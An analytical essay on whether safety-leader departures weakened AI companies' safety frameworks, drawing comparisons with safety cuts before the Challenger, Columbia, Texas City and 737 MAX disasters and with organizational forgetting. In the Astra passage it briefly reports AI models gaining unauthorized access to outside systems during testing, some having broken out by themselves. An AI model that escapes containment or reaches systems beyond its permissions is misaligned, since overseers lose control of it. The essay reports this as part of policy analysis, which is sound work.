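Departures might weaken commitments by removing people who would have resisted the changes, but that explanation doesn't fit Joaquin Quiñonero Candela well. He ran Preparedness when OpenAI began revising its framework, and the company says he helped write the revision. The explanation fits his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, better. OpenAI moved Mądry to other work in July 2024, and a former senior employee told Obsolete that he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, his removal may well have made later changes easier. But the new framework came out nine months later, and OpenAI was likely to lose someone in that time anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that his removal contributed.

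Candela's dates are consistent with his having left his role in protest before the policy changed, since he must have seen the draft, but little else supports this explanation. His announcement was about the pleasure of building things again. Someone leaving in protest might be tactful about the reason, but would probably not stay at OpenAI, as he did.

For April 2025, a common cause seems the most likely of the four. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times had reported the week before that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that description and called its practices rigorous. The day before the framework appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, but could not give the same reason, since many people considered it the best model available.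 Google's known safety leads had not left. Two companies with very different staffing neglected safety reports within weeks of each other, which suggests that both were in a hurry.

Jared Kaplan's case is even harder to explain by lost resistance. He was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer throughout the drafting of version 3.0 and defended it in public. A supporter of the explanation could reply that Karnofsky's arrival mattered more than the departures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that asks whether the company broke its promises, points out that he was not at Anthropic when it made them. People may find it easier to withdraw a promise that somebody else made. But Karnofsky knew the reasons for the old policy, and Kaplan had been at the company from the start.

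Early exits by staff who foresaw the new policy can't explain much at Anthropic either. The timing of Mrinank Sharma's resignation roughly fits, and staff were evidently discussing the policy. But the people with the most access to the drafts, including Kaplan, stayed.

Anthropic and Karnofsky differ on what drove the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic blames competition, but adds that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused alone, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky cites design flaws in the old policy first, and says the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Both reasons may be genuine. Neither depends on a departure, and either could have led to the same rewrite under a different officer.

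OpenAI's behavior in August 2026 is the clearest evidence against the idea that only safety leaders hold a company to its rules. Its main safety leaders had just left or moved to other work, yet it slowed Astra, as its framework required according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that many of Astra's workloads were still on hold eleven days later.

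Anthropic, whose officer had not changed, took the opposite position that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said it did not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have pushed them in the same direction, so a share offering alone can't explain their behavior. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but only after the company accidentally connected them to the internet, whereas OpenAI's had broken out by themselves. Anthropic's own slowdown, announced in November with still no known change of officer, also complicates the comparison. Eadicicco reported it as a pause in the general release of new advanced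 models.

Axios also quotes Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. If he is right, departures can make a company stricter, because its leaders want to keep the people who remain. None of the four explanations covers this possibility. It could also hide the effect of lost resistance. If exits weakened some frameworks and frightened other companies into tightening theirs, a count of all revisions might show no connection between departures and weaker commitments.

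OpenAI applied an existing rule when it slowed Astra, so that decision does not show whether or how it will change the rule. A paper the company published on 28 September gives some hints. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and adds that OpenAI is working on a framework to codify such practices. A binding rule of that kind would be a stricter commitment after heavy turnover, which would count against both the lost-resistance and early-exit explanations. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so the final framework may not require them.

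OpenAI's vacancy in 2025 is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It apparently had no head of preparedness from March 2025 until the following February. During the search for a replacement, Sam Altman described the job as "a critical role at an important time" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Resistance should have been lowest while the post was empty, but OpenAI published no further revision in that period after the April framework. It may have seen no need for another one so soon.

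### What evidence would decide?

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether the weaker clause appeared before or after the safety leader decided to leave. Publication dates can't show this. A company could provide the information without releasing the drafts by publishing, for each provision it weakened, the date of the first proposal and the job title of the person who made it.

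Anthropic already publishes more than most companies, but it doesn't publish the internal proposals behind its policy revisions. In May 2026 its policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which included the two biggest revisions. Even a good comparison only shows how one published text differs from the next, not whether someone had suggested a clause a year earlier and been refused.

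Anthropic's board has to approve every change to the policy, so there is probably a written record that would show whether a safety leader objected. If a safety leader objected to the same clause at three meetings, and the company adopted it at the first meeting after that person left, this would be strong evidence that the departure removed resistance to the change. If the company adopted the clause over the objection and the person resigned a week later, the natural reading would be that the change led to the resignation. If nobody objected, neither explanation would have much support, unless people had already learned not to object in writing.

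Exit interviews could supply the other missing date, which is when the person decided to leave. An outside interviewer should ask for that date, whether the person had read a draft of the new framework by then, and whether they would have stayed if the company had kept the old text. The interview should happen before the new framework is published, since anyone can claim afterwards to have expected it. The interviewer should also talk to people who stayed. If they had read the same draft and disliked it just as much, the draft is a less convincing reason for the departure.

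The last kind of evidence is revisions at companies whose safety leaders did not change. Google DeepMind is the only well-documented case so far. Its revisions were mostly stricter, as expected if departures weaken commitments by removing internal resistance. But it also dropped its autonomy threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in whole or in part, which fits better with the view that something else causes both departures and weaker commitments. Google also differs from its rivals in many other ways, including its size and other sources of income, so this one case can't show the effect of stable leadership. Meta, Microsoft and xAI could double the number of usable cases by stating who runs their frameworks and since when.

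OpenAI's new framework and Google's review of its own, due by April 2027, will help test whether departures weaken safety commitments. OpenAI's framework will be the first it has written since losing most of the people who oversaw the last one. If departures weaken commitments by removing people who would have resisted the changes, OpenAI should loosen its framework more than Google does, especially in the areas its former leaders ran. If the two companies loosen the same provisions, a common cause becomes much more likely.

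## Did safety functions shrink before disasters in aviation, spaceflight and energy?

Safety functions shrank before NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the companies mainly changed whom their engineers answered to. Official investigators linked most of these changes to the accidents. But they studied only organizations that had an accident, so their reports can't show how often such changes are followed by one.

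| Accident | What the organization cut or moved | How long before |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | Safety staff; reports of safety problems; a crew safety panel | Up to about five years |
| Columbia, February 2003 | Over half of NASA's own shuttle staff; program management; analysis of debris damage | Mostly five to ten years, but only months for the debris analysis |
| Texas City, March 2005 | Central safety group; trainers; control-room operators | Mostly one to six years |
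| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Engineers' reporting line | Months |
| 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | Control over the engineers who checked designs for the regulator | About nine years |

### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to "the silent safety program". After many hours of testimony, the commission had realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when the booster's engineers recommended a delay and managers decided to go ahead.

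NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982. The Marshall center, which managed the boosters, then lost safety staff through attrition as the number of flights rose, and headquarters reorganized and transferred its own safety staff several times. The commission does not say how many posts were lost. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

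In March 1983, NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to tell the shuttle program's managers in Houston about flight safety problems or trends. Martin Raines, the director of safety at the Johnson center in Houston, proposed the change himself, so weakening the rule did not require a safety leader to leave. He later explained that the old requirements were not productive for an operational shuttle.

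The end of the Crew Safety Panel looks more like a case of turnover. The panel brought together engineers, project managers and astronauts, and met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that did not take on its members or its work. But the commission also says that the panel had effectively ceased to exist in 1980 and that NASA had meant it to last only through the test flights, so the retirement seems to have completed a decline that had already begun.

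The commission used the O-rings to show the effect of these changes. Engineers found damage or a gas leak at the joint on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Nobody in the safety program put those figures together. Marshall's director of reliability and quality said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page at you" when properly assembled.

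Managers higher up knew even less. The commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 had gone to the program's managers. In 1985 Marshall formally restricted the next six launches because of O-ring erosion in another joint, but told nobody outside the center, although a rule required it to. The NASA official in charge of space flight heard that testing the joints at higher pressure would reduce the erosion, but this had probably made it worse by blowing holes in the protective putty.

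The commission concluded that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident, but did not claim that staff cuts alone had caused it. It said the trouble began with the joint's faulty design, which NASA and its contractor first failed to recognize, then failed to fix, and finally accepted as a risk. A larger safety staff would have been more likely to spot the trend, but would still have had to persuade managers who were playing it down.

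Investigators of the Columbia accident later blamed the safety cuts before Challenger on budget shortages. The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had instead attributed them to NASA's apparent belief that "routine" flights needed less safety work. If the commission was right, an organization can cut its safety staff even when it isn't short of money, because it believes the dangerous part is over.

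### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that many of the weaknesses from before the Challenger disaster had returned.

One of the Rogers Commission's main recommendations was an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centers still depended on the programs they checked for funding. In 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA set out to save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year. The cuts were partly a response to a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the commission and built up a bloated safety program.

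Between 1993 and 2002, the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own shuttle staff fell from 3,781 to 1,718, and its headquarters shuttle staff from 120 to 12. These figures cover all shuttle workers, so they don't show how many safety jobs NASA cut, though the board says safety personnel decreased dramatically. More than four-fifths of the total reduction had happened by 1997, over five years before the accident.

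Experts disagreed about whether this was dangerous. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended reducing the safety organization "without reducing safety." NASA's outside advisory panel on safety replied that this smacked of complacency. But in November 1996 the same panel found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Outside experts can evidently review such cuts carefully and miss the harm, or review them before it has had time to appear.

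The same year, NASA moved management of the shuttle program from headquarters back to the Johnson center, where it had been before Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, called this "a safety issue" and argued against it several times. He resigned when NASA's administrator went ahead. The link between a weaker arrangement and a departure is much clearer here than in any known case at the AI companies, because O'Connor's objection, the decision and his reason for leaving are all on record. NASA brought him back in 2002 as its head of safety.

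The remaining safety staff were poorly placed to object. Programs "bought" safety services from the centers, so a program's budget partly determined how much checking it got. One division chief at Johnson held four overlapping roles for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters, and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of work the chief was also responsible for.

Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, used to run the computer model that estimated damage from debris. Boeing transferred this work to Houston shortly before Columbia's last mission, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to move. In October 2002, NASA's shuttle program predicted that the transfer would increase the risk to missions through the end of 2003. NASA and its main contractor wrote a transition plan but did not fully carry it out. Columbia's last mission was the first on which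 the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and nobody asked the more experienced team for help.

It is hard to say how much difference that team would have made. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and then expected them to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Better analysts might have been more worried, but they would have had the same trouble proving the danger without pictures.

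The board thought that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also said that culture outlasts reorganizations and the departure of key people. NASA had appointed new directors at all three human spaceflight centers after Challenger, but the old habits came back. That counts against explaining an organization's safety mainly by who runs it. Staff turnover did matter in the debris analysis, which depended on skills that a few engineers had and their replacements had not yet learned.

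### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP had run the refinery since it merged with Amoco in 1999.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a long series of cuts at the Texas City refinery, many made before BP owned it. The refinery's fixed costs fell 52% between 1992 and 1999. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by another 25%, and Texas City nearly met that target. BP then ordered a further 25% cut in the refinery's capital spending for 2005, even though three major accidents had killed three people there in 2004.

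Some of the cuts can be followed all the way to the control room:

- BP had merged the control-room jobs for two units in 1999, and later added a third unit. By its own estimate, running all three normally took one operator about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, the operator also had to manage the restart.
- Safety reviews in 1999 and 2001 had both called for a second operator during startups. BP did not apply this to the part of the unit that exploded.
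- The training department for BP's sites in the area shrank from 28 people to 8 between 1998 and 2004, and its budget halved. Operators had no simulator on which to practice an unusual startup.

The operator had also worked 29 consecutive days, and broken instruments showed the liquid level in the tower falling when it was actually rising. A second, well-trained operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower but not leaving it.

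BP also dismantled Amoco's central safety organization, which had included a process safety group reporting to a senior vice president. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, rather than falls and other everyday injuries. BP split this work between different parts of the company. A separate panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that this had produced "a number of weak process safety voices". The refinery's low injury rate made it look safer than it was.

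The Baker panel also counted nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. Only weeks before the explosion, consultants had told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in so short a time, and that this made it very difficult to protect people. Because the warning came before the explosion, hindsight could not have influenced it. But the Chemical Safety Board does not link any particular change of manager to the overfilled tower, whereas it does make that link for the operators and trainers. The turnover of managers may explain why known problems went unfixed, but so may the lack of money.

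The refinery was also dangerous long before most of these changes. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people died there, and the vent stack was part of a system dating from the 1950s. In 1992 the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited a similar system there as unsafe, but later withdrew the citation as part of a settlement.

### Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX

BP had another disaster on 20 April 2010, when its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In the preceding months, BP had put the well's engineers and operations staff under separate lines of management. Three days before the blowout, John Guide, who led operations from shore, wrote to his manager that since the separation he no longer knew what he could and could not do.

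In 2011, the National Commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout blamed management failures at BP and its contractors. Its chief counsel's investigation described confusion over responsibilities at BP. But the most direct mistake was that the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test, which had shown that the cement had failed to seal the well. The confusion helps explain the hurried, changing plans of the last days better than it explains the misreading.

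The Columbia board had recommended making technical experts independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule, which is rather like BP's new arrangement. BP's experience is therefore poor evidence that separating engineers from operations is a mistake. It suggests that even a reasonable reorganization can be dangerous during a difficult job if the people involved don't know who decides what.

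In 2009, years before the two 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting Boeing select and manage the employees who checked its designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA had previously appointed these engineers itself. The crashes killed 346 people after software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that these employees had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that some of the employees knew a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, a result Boeing had found catastrophic, and that none of those who knew told the FAA. The change in oversight could plausibly have led to the crashes in this way, though engineers chosen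 by the FAA might have kept quiet too.

An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 found that, since the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The findings show that the problem is hard to fix, but they can't establish what caused the crashes because the panel examined Boeing several years later.

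### The organizations that had no accident

Investigators rarely look closely at refineries that cut their training staff and had no explosion, so such refineries could be common. Even a risky operation can go a long time without a disaster. In 1989 a research office of Congress estimated that if each shuttle flight had a 98% chance of success, NASA would have a 50% chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. NASA flew 87 missions safely between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. By the same arithmetic, the chance of that was about 17% if each flight had a 98% chance of success (0.98^87), and about 42% if each had a 99% chance. The safe flights must have made NASA's cuts look harmless, but they were weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

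Suppose an organization cuts its safety staff and doubles the risk of disaster from 1% to 2% per flight. Over the next 25 flights, its chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 78% to 60%. Most organizations that made such cuts would still avoid a disaster, so no commission would investigate them. We could not tell from accident reports alone whether the cuts had raised the risk, because investigators would find cuts before some of the disasters either way.

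Investigators who search enough records are also likely to find a reorganization or a budget cut at almost any large company, especially if they look back several years. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews, and investigators at Boeing went back nine years.

The Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, so those problems alone can't explain why Texas City was the one that exploded. The head of another BP refinery considered the 25% cut of 1999 unsafe and refused to make it in full. That refinery would be a good comparison with Texas City, but the Chemical Safety Board does not say what happened there afterwards.

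Merritt (2007), who chaired that board, told Congress that the causes of BP's pipeline failures at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska had "strong echoes in Texas City." These causes included budget pressure, staff reductions and a series of reorganizations. The comparison helps explain BP, but it does not supply the missing cases, because Prudhoe Bay is another failure.

The investigations are much better evidence of how a cut can do damage than of how often it does. The Rogers Commission observed that NASA had changed its reporting rules before an accident, but it also looked for the reports and established that they had never reached the managers who needed them. That finding would hold even if a hundred other organizations had made the same change without having an accident.

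### What carries over to AI companies

One difference between AI developers and these organizations is that aviation and oil refining had outside regulators, while AI safety frameworks remain largely voluntary. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because those regulators did limited checking of their own. In the 20 years before the Texas City refinery explosion, OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, and collected $77,860 in penalties. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing. NASA largely supervised itself, with advice from a panel that had no power to stop a launch.

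A larger difference is in what people knew about the risks. NASA's engineers could measure O-ring erosion after a flight, and the vent stack at Texas City had released flammable material eight times before the explosion. AI safety frameworks mostly cover harms that have never happened, so evaluators have far fewer warning signs to count. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach are beginning to provide some, but a safety team at an AI company could do its job well and still find no trend, and it has less evidence to cite when somebody proposes cutting its budget.

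Whatever the technology, people find it hard to check a project that controls their budget, pay or career. NASA's centers and Boeing both had this problem, and OpenAI created a version of it when it merged safety into research. Moving a safety team out of the project only partly solves this, because its members still need information and the authority to act on what they find.

A small change in reporting can also hide a danger from the people who make decisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework narrowed access to safety reports, a change in the same direction as NASA's in 1983, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI has missed a warning because of it. OpenAI's leaders also still receive the committee's findings, whereas NASA's managers did not receive Marshall's.

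The transfer of the debris analysis may be the closest parallel to a change of safety staff at an AI company. The program had identified the risk and planned for it, but still left inexperienced people to handle an emergency alone. Similarly, an evaluator who takes over a set of tests could run them correctly without knowing when a model has become too capable for the results to mean much. This gap in knowledge would be hard to notice until an unusual result appeared.

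After a long period without accidents, managers can also come to believe that they have more safety staff than they need. A developer that has released twenty models without a catastrophe is in much the same position as NASA after a long run of safe flights, but it knows even less about the risk of each release.

Headcount comparisons apply less well to AI companies. A refinery needs enough trained people on every shift, but an AI company can automate many of its tests, so a smaller safety team might do as much as a larger one did before. Counting departures would then exaggerate the loss, unless the people who left were the ones who knew which test results to distrust.

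The accidents also show a limit of judging companies by the text of their frameworks. NASA loosened its reporting rules, but Marshall also ignored a rule that it should report launch restrictions. BP's policy required managers to consider the safety effects of reorganizations, but they generally didn't. The Chemical Safety Board wanted federal regulators to require such assessments. An AI company could likewise leave its framework unchanged while losing the people able to carry it out.

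## How does a company forget why a safety rule was written?

A company can forget why it wrote a safety rule long before it drops the rule, because written rules often leave out the event that made them necessary. Suppose Heron's developer requires thirty days of outside testing because the laboratory that tested an earlier model found no serious flaw until day 22. The framework includes the thirty-day requirement but doesn't mention that finding. Once nobody at the company remembers the flaw, the number thirty looks arbitrary.

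### Where a company keeps what it knows

In 1991 the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described five places inside an organization, and archives outside it, that hold knowledge of its past. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) defines the five internal ones. The table applies the whole scheme to the thirty-day rule.

| Where knowledge is kept | What it might hold about the rule |
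|---|---|
| Individuals | An evaluator's memory of the flaw on day 22 |
| Culture | The story older staff tell newcomers, and a general distrust of short tests |
| Procedures | A release checklist that requires thirty days |
| Structure | A job whose holder must book the laboratory and read its report |
| Workplace | A shared office where evaluators overhear plans to shorten the test |
| Outside archives | The laboratory's own copy of its report, news stories, former employees |

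If the evaluator resigns, the company loses that person's memory of why the rule was written and one of the people who told the story. It could still call and ask, so the evaluator becomes one of its outside archives. If the evaluator is reassigned, the memory stays in the company, but colleagues may stop using it, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they used it recently and when it comes through regular channels. Dissolving the team can remove the shared office, the stories and the job of reading the laboratory's report all at once, leaving people who follow the rule but nobody responsible for it.

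Ordinary turnover is slow to erase something several people know. If five people remember day 22, and each independently has a 25% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all five have left after three years is about 6%. If only one person remembers it, the chance is about 58%. But people who know the same thing tend to work on the same team, and a reorganization can separate them all at once.

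### Why the reason goes first

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on the subject, argues that organizations turn experience into routines, which include rules, procedures and shared beliefs. A routine can outlast most of the people who created it, leaving their successors with "the lessons, but not the history". One cause is that writing things down takes time. A safety committee that has spent three meetings arguing over a threshold, with a model waiting for release, has little reason to spend a fourth recording the options it rejected.

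The missing history does no harm until somebody proposes changing the rule, and that person is often new. Levitt and March report that new leaders tend to judge an organization's past results more harshly than their predecessors did. A new head of evaluations may therefore be inclined to see an unexplained rule as one of the previous leadership's mistakes.

Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, distinguishes forgetting a technique from "double-loop forgetting", the deeper loss of the thinking behind it. Broekema's example of double-loop forgetting is an organization that loses the rationale for a strategy when its executive board changes. Heron's evaluators would suffer the milder loss if they forgot how to brief the outside laboratory, and the deeper one if they could still brief it perfectly but no longer knew what the thirty days were for.

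Broekema also expects the risk of forgetting to be lowest when a single unit learns, stores and applies a lesson, and highest when an outside body learns it and has to pass it to the organization. Investigators of the Columbia accident, for instance, found that NASA had forgotten much of what an outside commission had taught it. Heron's rule is in the high-risk group because a laboratory found the flaw, a committee wrote the rule, and the evaluators carry it out. Real developers face the same risk whenever an outside evaluator finds a problem.

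Some forgetting is deliberate. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, built a theory of organizational forgetting from an exploratory study of several cases. A related article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, sorts forgetting by whether it is accidental and whether the knowledge is new or well established:

| | New knowledge | Established knowledge |
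|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Failure to capture | Memory decay |
| Deliberate | Avoiding bad habits | Unlearning |

If the evaluators never told anyone about day 22, the company failed to capture the lesson. If everyone once knew but the last of them has retired, the company's memory decayed. If the company reviewed the evidence and concluded that ten days were enough, it unlearned the rule. An outsider comparing two versions of the framework would see the same deletion in all three cases.

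### What researchers have measured

Research on organizational memory has many more theories than measurements. Broekema, whose article is conceptual, writes that the understanding of how organizations lose memory is still at an early stage. Fiedler and Welpe point out that Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative studies of organizational memory, and that little had changed since.

The best-measured work concerns factories. From the 1930s, researchers found that the labor needed to build an aircraft fell as a manufacturer built more of them. The pattern roughly fits

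C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a)

where C(n) is the labor cost of the nth aircraft and a is a constant that measures how fast the factory learns. If a is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the labor cost by about 20%. According to Levitt and March, most studies find that a factory's total past output affects its costs more than the growing experience of individual workers does. Much of what a factory learns must therefore be in its tools, layout and procedures, where a resignation can't remove it.

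That is mildly reassuring about turnover, but it applies poorly to safety frameworks. A factory learns something about its methods from every aircraft it finishes, whereas Levitt and March name rare, dangerous events as a case in which organizations learn badly from experience.

Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at companies with several units in German-speaking Europe, mostly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Companies with more standardized procedures also had better organizational memory, and writing information down statistically accounted for that entire link. So standard procedures seem to help memory because people have to put things in writing to create them. But a survey cannot show that the writing caused the better memory, and this one did not follow any company after people left.

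### Fogbank

The United States government once forgot something about a material codenamed Fogbank, which it had made for the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. Its composition is secret, but The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, placed between the two stages of the bomb. The government stopped making Fogbank around 1990 and later dismantled the plant.

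In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of how the material was made, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

The agency listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks and made a sensible plan, but carried it out badly. It planned to open a new plant early enough to relearn the process over two years, but the plant started about a year late. In the meantime, it was going to practice in the pilot plant, but after 2003 it temporarily moved the money to other weapons. It also considered developing a substitute material and dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

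In its own review of an earlier warhead program, the agency had found that assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" were often wrong, but it did not apply that lesson.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

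The Los Alamos weapons laboratory later explained the technical problem in an article that The War Zone summarizes. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the modern plant made purer Fogbank than the old one. The warhead depended on the old impurity, so the agency had to revise the process to put the impurity back.

The NNSA denies that it forgot the recipe for FOGBANK. In answers reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulty of restarting a complex process but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the job harder. That is close to the account it denies, because a recipe can list every step without explaining which ones matter. Perhaps nobody in the 1980s knew the impurity was important, in which case even perfect records and a long interview with every retiring engineer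 would not have revealed it.

Lost knowledge was only part of the trouble, since GAO found that the new plant's late start matched the program's delay almost exactly. The agency would have had to relearn the process anyway, but it left itself half the time it had planned. Some people also had a political interest in the story. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* criticizes them for citing the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build new warheads, and argues that the agency only needed to give some priority to making the material again.

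### OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models

Fogbank shows how an organization can lose the knowledge behind a physical process. The best case to trace for a safety framework provision is OpenAI's 2023 promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. OpenAI removed that promise in April 2025. Outsiders can see some of the steps and have to guess at the rest.

| Step | What happened | Basis |
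|---|---|---|
| The risk | Extra training might bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss | Documented |
| The promise | OpenAI commits to the tests in its first framework | Documented |
| The lost detail | The arguments for the promise stay in a few people's heads | Inferred |
| The new reading | Later staff see an expensive test of a model nobody will release | Inferred |
| The lapse | Published reports show no such test of newer models after GPT-4o | Documented, but OpenAI may have run tests it did not publish |
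| The removal | The promise is missing from the second framework | Documented |
| The unanswered argument | OpenAI drops the promise without dealing with the original risk | Inferred from what it published |

In the first framework, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to be sure of "testing for any possible worst-case scenarios". This gives the purpose but describes no scenario, so readers have to work out who would do the extra training. It could be a thief who has stolen the model's weights and can train it however they like.

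A newcomer who didn't consider that someone might steal the model weights could easily see the test as a waste. Staff would have to build a dangerous version of each model for each kind of misuse, while OpenAI was releasing models more and more often. The public would never get these versions, because the company kept the weights of its main models private. Staff would have to repeat the work at every launch and might never see its benefit. Someone could therefore remove the requirement without being hostile to safety.

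OpenAI still states the purpose in the second framework, where it promises to measure "the full extent of model capabilities". Levitt and March describe rules that survive without their reasons, but this framework keeps the general aim without the specific method. That loss is harder to spot because the remaining sentence sounds at least as demanding as the old one.

OpenAI's remark that its tests had to keep up with frequent releases does not explain why abilities that only fine-tuning would reveal no longer mattered, though it is a fair point about the burden of testing.

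However, OpenAI still knew how to run such tests and what they were for. In August 2025, less than four months after it removed the promise, it published research on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practice on security competitions.

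This points to unlearning more than to memory decay. OpenAI may have decided to run these tests only when outsiders will be able to fine-tune a model. That policy would be coherent, and it would fit the second framework, which mentions fine-tuning in connection with releasing weights. But it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights and fine-tunes the model. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI considered that case and judged its security good enough, or whether nobody raised it.

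The people who edited the framework may also have known less than the company's staff did collectively. The former employee who told Obsolete that it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised also could not tell whether the company had kept its promises or who was working on them. Staff can look up a promise in a public framework, although OpenAI had made others elsewhere, for example at the Seoul summit. Staff who don't know whom to ask will find it much harder to learn whether the company kept a promise.

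The statement comes from one anonymous person whose job and dates of employment are unknown, and many employees at any large company could not recite its safety policy. The same statement would be much more worrying from someone who helped revise the framework.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", the risks it had not yet identified. The second version of its Preparedness Framework dropped the explicit mention of them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an outside comparison of the two versions, objects that OpenAI would now revise the framework once a new danger became known, whereas the old approach treated undiscovered dangers as a threat in their own right. OpenAI could reply that it still assesses which risks to track or research further. Either way, an outside reader restated the original purpose, and a company can't control that use of outside archives.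 Anyone can still read the 2023 text, and Mądry's account of the Preparedness team's approach, written while he ran the team, remains on a Senate website.

### The case for forgetting

MIT Sloan Management Review argues that a company that wants to change must often forget old knowledge that traps it in the past. Levitt and March describe one such trap, in which an organization gets so practiced at an inferior method that a better one it has barely tried never seems worth the trouble. A safety team that has spent two years perfecting a set of multiple-choice biology questions could be in this position.

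They also describe "superstitious learning", in which people draw a confident lesson from results that their actions did not cause. A developer that has released twenty models without a disaster may credit whatever routines came before each release. Someone who took part in all twenty releases will find it harder to doubt those routines than a newcomer would, which is an argument for the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI was also probably right to abandon its 2023 method of judging safeguards by repeating the same tests on a protected model, whatever the method's inventors had intended.

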